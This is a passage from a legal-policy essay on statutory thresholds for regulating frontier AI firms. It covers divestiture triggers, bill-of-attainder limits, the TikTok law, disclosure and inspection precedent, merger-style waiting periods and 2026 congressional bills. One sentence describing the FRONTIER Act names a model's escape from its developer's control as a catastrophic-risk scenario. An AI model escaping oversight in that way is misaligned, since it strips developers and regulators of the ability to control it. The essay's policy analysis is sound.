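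This seems to be a working automatic trigger for divestiture, but a mild one. Congress chose 39 per cent largely because the two biggest owners, Viacom and News Corporation, were already just below it and would not have to sell anything. It also exempted owners that exceeded the limit because the population in their areas grew. An owner could therefore reach the trigger only by choosing to buy something, whereas a company's AI power score might pass 90 because a rival collapsed or customers liked its product.

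The FCC voted to repeal its national TV ownership limit on 6 August 2026 and published the final rule on 12 November (FCC, 2026). It will now decide case by case whether a large deal serves the public interest. According to CNN's *FCC repeals national TV ownership cap, a win for Trump-aligned broadcasters* (2026), supporters of the limit promised to sue because they think only Congress can remove it. The Los Angeles Times' *FCC votes in favor of lifting limits on TV station ownership* (2026) reports that critics also fear the FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, will use his new discretion to reward owners friendly to President Trump. A fixed limit gives an official less room to favor particular owners, but only while it stays in force. An AI statute should state plainly whether the regulator may repeal or relax the levels the statute sets.

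### Size limits in Israel and South Korea

Israel passed a law in 2013 to break up the family-controlled groups that dominated its economy. The law limited each group to two layers of publicly traded companies, one controlling the other. It also barred anyone from controlling both a large financial institution, with assets above 40 billion shekels, and a large non-financial company, broadly one with sales or debts above 6 billion shekels. A government committee publishes a list of the groups above thresholds like these. Israeli administrative law generally requires officials to hear a company before deciding against it, so a company could dispute its listing, but not the limits themselves.

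Existing groups had up to six years to comply, and that time mattered more than any hearing. The Delek group used nearly all of it before selling control of Phoenix, a large insurer, to two American investment firms in 2019. Eduardo Elsztain's IDB group removed a layer more easily in 2017 by moving its stake in Discount Investment, which owned much of the group's business, to a private company that Elsztain also controlled. This met the test without reducing his power. Counting layers is easy and objective, but owners can change the count by restructuring their holdings while keeping control.

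South Korea regulates big business groups in two tiers, based on their assets. Every year its Fair Trade Commission collects the groups' accounts and shareholdings and publishes a list, normally by 1 May. Groups with assets of at least 5 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) must disclose their ownership and large internal deals, and face limits on favours to the controlling family. Above a higher threshold, companies in the same group also may not own shares in each other or guarantee each other's debts. In May 2025 that threshold was 11.6 trillion won, and 46 of the 92 groups listed that year were above it.

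The higher level used to be a fixed sum. In 2016 this put the internet company Kakao, which had reached 5 trillion won, under the same restrictions as Samsung, which was almost 70 times larger. The government doubled the level within months and later restored the 5 trillion won level for disclosure requirements only. Since 2024 the higher level has been 0.5 per cent of the country's gross domestic product, so it rises without anyone deciding by how much. Congress could similarly tie an AI compute threshold to a published index, so that it would have less need to trust an agency to set the number.

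Disputes in Korea are often about who controls a group rather than how large it is. In 2017 Lee Hae-jin, the founder of the internet company Naver, went to the commission in person to argue that he did not control the company, since he owned only about 4 per cent of it. The commission named him as the controlling person anyway. A company can challenge its listing in court. Even the higher tier requires a group to sell only the shares its companies hold in each other, and a newly listed group has a year to do it. Korea therefore provides good evidence that a numerical threshold can trigger disclosure and limits on ownership structure every year without a full hearing, but little evidence about forced sales of whole divisions.

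### When Congress names the company

All these laws applied to a class, even if the class was small. A legislature worried about one company might prefer to name it or write a test that only that company meets. The main obstacle to either approach in the United States is the ban on bills of attainder.

The leading case is *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). After Richard Nixon resigned, Congress passed a law that named him and ordered officials to take custody of his presidential papers and tapes. He called it a bill of attainder, but the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two. Naming someone is not enough, because the law must also punish. The Court looked for punishment in three ways:

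- whether the burden resembles a historical punishment, such as imprisonment, confiscation or a ban from an occupation;
- whether the law reasonably serves some purpose other than punishment;
- whether the record shows that legislators meant to punish.

The Supreme Court called Nixon "a legitimate class of one" because earlier presidents' papers were already safe in libraries, while he had made an agreement that would have allowed his tapes to be destroyed.

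Companies have usually lost under this test. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 named 20 regional telephone companies and allowed them to publish electronically only through separate businesses. In *BellSouth v. FCC* (1998), the D.C. Circuit held that this restriction was not punishment, because the companies controlled the local telephone lines that other publishers needed, they could still publish through an affiliate, and the restriction expired after four years. The court thought it reasonable for Congress to prevent an abuse that had not yet happened.

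The ban still has some force. In *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002), another federal appeals court struck down a New York law that stopped one electricity company from charging its customers for the costs of an outage at its nuclear plant. Legislators had blamed the company for the outage, and the court concluded that they were punishing it.

### TikTok

The closest real law to the top tier of the hypothetical statute is the TikTok law, which President Biden signed on 24 April 2024. It named ByteDance and TikTok and barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States after 270 days unless ByteDance sold it. No official had to make a finding first, and ByteDance had no right to a hearing before the ban. The law applied to other apps only if they had more than a million monthly users and an owner controlled by a "foreign adversary", and the President found that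 they threatened national security, after public notice and a public report to Congress.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the law on 6 December 2024. It rejected the attainder claim because the law served a security purpose and ByteDance could escape the ban by selling. The judges also noted that the company had spent years negotiating with the government over its concerns, so it had little basis for claiming it had not been heard. On 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the free-speech claim, the only one before it. The justices accepted the government's worry that China could obtain data on some 170 million American users. They stressed that their ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

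In *Ralls*, the President had to show a company his unclassified evidence before making it sell some wind farms. Congress has no comparable duty when it orders a sale itself. ByteDance was protected instead by the 270 days before the ban began, which gave two courts time to consider its case. The invented statute provides for neither a delay nor court review.

The deal closed on 22 January 2026, a year late. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but President Trump repeatedly ordered officials not to enforce the statute. The duty to divest was self-executing and had a fixed date, but it still depended on whether the President wanted to enforce it. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15 per cent of a new American company, and other investors took about 35 per cent. The parties set ByteDance's stake at 19.9 per cent, just under the 20 per cent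 at which the law would still have treated the app as foreign-controlled. ByteDance also kept the American advertising and shopping businesses, and it licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new company.

### A score that only one company can reach

If only one AI company scores above 90 when the hypothetical statute takes effect, that alone does not make the law a bill of attainder, because other companies could later pass 90 and that company could fall below it. In *Communist Party v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1961), the Supreme Court found no attainder in a law that people could escape by changing their current conduct. A score component based on a company's current share of computing fits that description, but one that gives 30 points to any company that released a popular chatbot before 2023 does not, because no company can now join or leave that group.

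Even if the statute applied to a closed group, a court would still ask whether the sale was a punishment. The government could argue that it wants to reduce power, not to blame anyone, and *North American*, *BellSouth* and the TikTok ruling all support that argument. The company would need something like the New York record, perhaps speeches about punishing it for its chief executive's politics, or evidence that a much milder remedy would plainly have achieved the stated aim. Its case would also be stronger if the statute gave it no way to lower its score before the sale, so allowing even six months to get below 90 would make the law considerably safer.

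Article 19 of the German constitution deals with the problem more directly by requiring a law that restricts a basic right to apply generally and not just to a single case. But in 1969 the Constitutional Court upheld a law on workers' representation that had been written with one steel company, Rheinstahl, in mind. It reasoned that a legislature may regulate a single case if no other such case exists and there are objective reasons for the rule. An AI company that really was the only one in its position would therefore have trouble in Germany too if it argued that a divestiture law singled it out.

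## Disclosure, inspection and temporary halts

A duty to file a report, admit an inspector or wait a few weeks takes far less from a company than a forced sale does, and bills in Congress already tie such duties to numerical thresholds. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer would have to publish a report with each new model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over 36 months would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Above $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending, it would have to give a licensed outside evaluator access to its unredacted records at any time.

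### Reports to a regulator

In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court explained why such duties usually need no hearing. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded detailed reports from several salt producers to check that they had obeyed an order to stop coordinating their prices. The companies called this a fishing expedition. Justice Jackson replied that an agency may ask for information merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law, but the demand must be within the agency's authority, reasonably definite and relevant to its inquiry.

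A regulator decides nothing about a company by requiring it to file a report. The company can dispute the figures if the regulator later uses them to impose a levy or a halt. But Jackson expected a company that found a demand excessive to ask the Commission to narrow it before going to court.

Numerical thresholds have also long triggered reporting duties. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Investment managers with at least $100 million in certain securities must report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The D.C. Circuit rejected a free-speech challenge to that duty in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), partly because confidential disclosure to a regulator differs from compelled disclosure to the public.

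A regulator cannot justify every demand for information by promising to keep it confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their lists of major donors, because the state rarely used the lists and disclosure could discourage people from donating. A regulator would face the same objection if it demanded the names of everyone who funds an AI company's political work, but not if it demanded the company's chip inventory.

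### Statements to the public

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make a company speak, but the government can require more when the company is selling something. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to say so, because the statement was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and concerned his own services. Such a requirement is allowed if it is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome.

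The Court read that exception narrowly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. By five votes to four, the Court held that the law was probably unconstitutional. The exception did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' and concerned abortion, a controversial subject. The Court also reasoned that California could have advertised its services itself.

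*X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision, comes closer to an AI transparency law. California required social media companies with more than $100 million in revenue to report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. They sent the reports to the state's Attorney General, who would publish them. The state called this simple transparency about a product. The court thought the law probably made companies state opinions on contested political questions, and applied its strictest test. In February 2025 California agreed not to enforce those reporting requirements.

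The same court has been more willing to let states require disclosure of commercial facts. When it upheld Oregon's drug-price law in 2025, it rejected the industry's free-speech claim as well as its takings claim. In March 2026, the trial judge in xAI's case also rejected a free-speech argument for suspending California's training-data law, and an appeal is pending. Colorado's AI law might have produced another ruling, but the state replaced it in May with a milder version before any court had decided the suits by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

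On these precedents, the disclosure rung at 40 is fairly safe if it asks for training compute, ownership and the results of specified tests, subject to the trade-secret limits described earlier. A duty to publish a safety framework is a little riskier, because the company must set out its views on what counts as an unacceptable danger. But those views concern the hazards of its own product, and the company chooses them, so *Zauderer* probably fits better than *X Corp.*

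Making the company publish its own power score would be a mistake. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule that made companies say their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", meaning free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Making a company state that "our power is dangerously concentrated" has the same defect, since the company would have to condemn itself in the government's terms. The regulator can avoid the problem by collecting the figures and publishing the score in its own name.

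### Opening the records

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, applies to inspectors' demands for records. Los Angeles let the police look at any hotel's guest register on demand, and an owner who refused could get six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down this rule by five votes to four. It held that an owner must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing it.

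The Court did not think this would hinder the police much, because most owners would simply hand over the register. If an officer feared that an owner would alter it, the officer could guard it until the review. For an AI company, the equivalent would be an order to preserve the records for a few days.

The inspection rung therefore can't be wholly automatic. The duty to admit inspectors can start at a score of 50, but a company that objects to a particular demand needs a quick review first. The FRONTIER Act leaves unclear whether it would get one. The Act's evaluators are private organisations, but the Fourth Amendment probably still applies, because in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. A developer that turned an evaluator away could owe up to $1 million per violation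 for each day. Only a court can impose that penalty, but if the case takes 30 days, a company that loses might owe $30 million for seeking review. Congress could easily fix this by suspending the penalty during a short review.

### Whether frontier AI is closely regulated

*Patel* does not protect businesses in closely regulated industries, whose owners can expect surprise inspections. The Supreme Court has recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. It refused to add hotels, because nothing inherent in running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

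That test may suit frontier AI better than it suited hotels. The industry's youth does not disqualify it. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Court pointed out that if only old industries qualified, the government could never make surprise inspections of a new and dangerous one such as nuclear power. The Court gave more weight to how thoroughly and regularly the government supervised the business.

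By that measure, frontier AI probably does not qualify yet. California's law mostly requires publication. Defense One (2026) reported that the President's order of June 2026 encouraged developers to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release but forbade agencies to impose licensing or preclearance. By October the administration was nonetheless running what *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system, under a framework it had not published. That framework is poor support for surprise inspections, because *New York v. Burger* (1987) held that the rules for inspecting even a closely regulated business must be certain and regular enough to take the place of a warrant. Nobody can judge whether rules they have not seen meet that standard.

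If Congress passed a licensing statute along the lines Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed, surprise inspections would be much easier to defend. Her proposal, which is a framework and not yet a bill, is modelled on national banking. Congress itself would decide whether any AI company valued at $1 billion or more may do business, and a new federal body would charter the smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Even under such a statute, offering a day or two for review would be simpler than litigating whether surprise inspections are lawful.

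### The merger waiting period

The best working model for a temporary halt is the waiting period before a large merger, which thousands of American companies have accepted without a hearing. Under section 18a of title 15 of the US Code, two companies planning a large merger or purchase must notify the antitrust agencies and wait before completing the deal. Since February 2026, this has applied to deals worth more than $133.9 million if the companies are large enough, and to nearly all deals above $535.5 million whatever the companies' size. These thresholds rise each year with the national economy.

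The wait is normally 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer to shareholders. The agencies can end it early. They can also ask for more documents before it expires, which usually extends it until 30 days after both companies have supplied them. Once the wait ends, the companies may complete the deal unless the government persuades a judge to stop it.

So the pause starts and ends by law, and the government bears the burden of making its effect permanent. Speaking as a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, Rinner (2025) stressed in *DAAG Bill Rinner's Remarks to the GW-Milbank Antitrust Salon* that the end of the wait is not approval, because "you don't need to ask for permission to do a deal". An agency that does nothing can no longer delay the deal without going to court, although it can still sue later.

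The invented rung at 70 instead stops acquisitions for twelve months, whatever the regulator learns in the first week, and a company cannot shorten the halt by producing documents. Many merger agreements let either side withdraw if the deal has not closed within about a year, so a halt of that length would end most purchases that a 30-day wait would only delay.

### A ban on large purchases

A legislature might prefer to forbid the biggest purchases outright. Senator Elizabeth Warren's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Prohibiting Anticompetitive Mergers Act of 2022* (2022), would have banned any acquisition that met one of three tests:

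- the buyer would hold more than $5 billion of the target's shares and assets;
- the buyer would have more than 33 per cent of any relevant market, or 25 per cent of a labour market as an employer;
- the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index would end above 1,800, having risen by more than 100.

A merger of two quite small companies could fail the last test. If six companies hold 30, 20, 20, 14, 10 and 6 per cent of a market, the index is 2,032. Merging the two smallest adds 120, so the bill would forbid the merger, although it might help them compete with the other four.

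The $5 billion test is by far the best automatic trigger of the three because it does not require defining a market. But it leaves a loophole for deals like Microsoft's with Inflection, an AI start-up. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology, without buying the company. The bill covered purchases of "any part" of a company's assets, but lawyers could argue for years about whether a group of engineers counts as an asset.

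Congress has already enacted one ban of this type. Since 1994 a bank has generally been barred from buying a bank in another state if it would then hold more than 10 per cent of the country's insured deposits. A bank may still exceed 10 per cent by attracting customers, and the ban exempts purchases of failing banks, which let JPMorgan Chase buy First Republic in 2023.

A ban on future purchases is easier to justify without a hearing than most heavy remedies, because the buyer loses nothing it already owns. The target may be hurt more, since a start-up that is running out of money may have only one possible buyer, and that buyer may have a score of 74. Congress could add an exception for failing companies, as it did for banks, but whether a company is failing would then be relevant, so under *Bell v. Burson* somebody would have to hear evidence on it.

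### Waiting before a model builds the next one

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested applying a similar pause to AI research in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A lab with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. This wait resembles the merger rule more than a twelve-month halt does, because it is short and ends on a known date.

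The more useful a model is, the more research a lab loses by waiting to use it. If the model would make the lab's research 50 per cent faster, then in a 90-day wait the lab does 90 days' work instead of 135, a loss of 45 days' work at its old speed. If the model would triple the pace, the lab loses 180 days' work. The government also has the best reason to want a wait when the model would speed up research the most.

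Defining the trigger is the harder problem. A deal has a price, but "much stronger" is a comparison between models, and a statute would have to turn it into a number. Kaplan's figures from Anthropic's internal index put o3 twelve points above GPT-4.5, which might or might not count as "much stronger". If a company's own index were the legal test, the company could change the index. A government laboratory could run the test instead, but the company would then need a quick way to challenge the result, which it could do during the wait.

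### What the 2026 bills would let officials stop

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Under the first two, an official would have to judge a model dangerous before the government could block it, and meeting a numerical threshold would not be enough.

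Rep. Lori Trahan published a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November but had not released the text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The July text, published by her office as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), details the procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

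| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Provisional order, on a preliminary determination | Lapses after 45 days at most |
| Company asks for a hearing | Within 10 days of the order |
| Hearing and decision | Within 30 days of the request |
| Final order, on a written finding | Lapses after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it on a new finding |
| Court sets a schedule for a challenge | Within 10 days of the lawsuit |

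The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the provisional order. The Secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent to wait, but must explain why in writing. At the hearing, the company sees the information behind the order, and the Secretary must justify it. This process gives the company much more protection than the horse trainer had in *Barchi*, and it resembles the urgent procedure the D.C. Circuit accepted in Anthropic's case.

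The limits on courts are more doubtful. No court may review a provisional order on ordinary legal grounds until there is a final order. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, a company can lose 45 days without a judge reviewing whether the evidence supported it. The bill preserves claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. It does not clearly preserve a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a critic, which is roughly what Anthropic proved in California. After *Webster v. Doe*, a court would probably still hear that claim, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that expressly preserves it.

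The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which decides only whether the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. If the government later sues to collect a penalty of up to $10 million a day, the company cannot contest the order's validity in that suit.

The SAFE AI Act, now an outline and discussion draft, would set binding safety standards and let the Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also let a Commerce Department testing centre require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities. This limit could become a numerical trigger if the centre expressed it as a figure. Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, but the power to order emergency halts would do so almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,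 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes that power as one for "a serious and immediate danger" and promises due process, but does not explain what hearing a company would get.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to an automatic halt, because it would keep every advanced model off the market until an official approved its release. Delay would favour the government, whereas under the merger rule government delay favours the company. A developer would therefore need a deadline for the decision as much as a right to appeal against it. Unless the final bill provides otherwise, a developer could challenge a refusal under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on suing federal agencies.

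Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a simpler, numerical threshold. Their bill would forbid releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in government testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but only Congress could adopt it.

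Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that uses much the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act but would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The company would get a court hearing before losing anything, unless the judge issued a temporary order in an emergency. Going to court takes time, but courts can grant temporary orders within hours.

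Officials have already halted models without any such procedure. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted them by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A legal technology company sued over the controls. The July FRONTIER text would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophe. That clause might protect a company more than the hearing does.

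### When a pause becomes a deprivation

Even a short pause can be a deprivation under the Due Process Clause when it is ordered against one company. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that schools in Columbus, Ohio, could not suspend pupils for up to ten days without telling them the charge and hearing their side. The length of the suspension affected how elaborate the hearing had to be, but ten days was long enough to require one. An order to withdraw a model that customers already use would therefore probably be a deprivation from the first day, although in an emergency the hearing could come a few days later.

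The merger wait avoids this problem because Congress imposed it on every deal above a certain size, and no official singles anyone out. A 90-day wait for every much stronger model could be defended in the same way. But even a general rule can last long enough to become a ban in practice. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court refused to treat a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe as automatically a taking, but suggested that courts should be especially sceptical of freezes lasting more than a year. Unlike land, a model held back for twelve months may be obsolete before anyone can buy it, so a court should be sceptical sooner in an AI case.

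There is no exact line between these cases. A halt of up to about 90 days looks defensible as an automatic rule if it has a fixed end and a way to correct the measurement while it runs. The hypothetical twelve-month halt on training and releasing models does not look defensible, because a company whose true score was 68 could lose a generation of products before anyone checked the measurement.

### Whether stopping a release restricts speech

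A developer could also argue that blocking a model's release is censorship. Courts have not settled whether a model or its output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a Florida judge declined to treat a chatbot's words as speech. By contrast, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the law targeted what the code did, not what it expressed.

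A halt based on a model's ability to help with cyberattacks would probably get the same intermediate treatment, but one imposed because officials disliked the model's politics would get much stricter review. The developer would have its strongest argument if it wanted to publish the weights for anyone to study, and its weakest if the halt only stopped it from using the model in its own research. Amodei's wait therefore raises less of a speech problem than the MONITOR Act's approval rule.

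If releasing a model counts as speech, the procedure would have to change. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that a censor must either approve a film within a short fixed time or go to court to stop it, and that the court must decide promptly. The merger waiting period and Anthropic's draft work in nearly this way. The MONITOR Act would need to set a short deadline and require the government to sue. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review would be hard to defend, even for a model that turned out to be dangerous.
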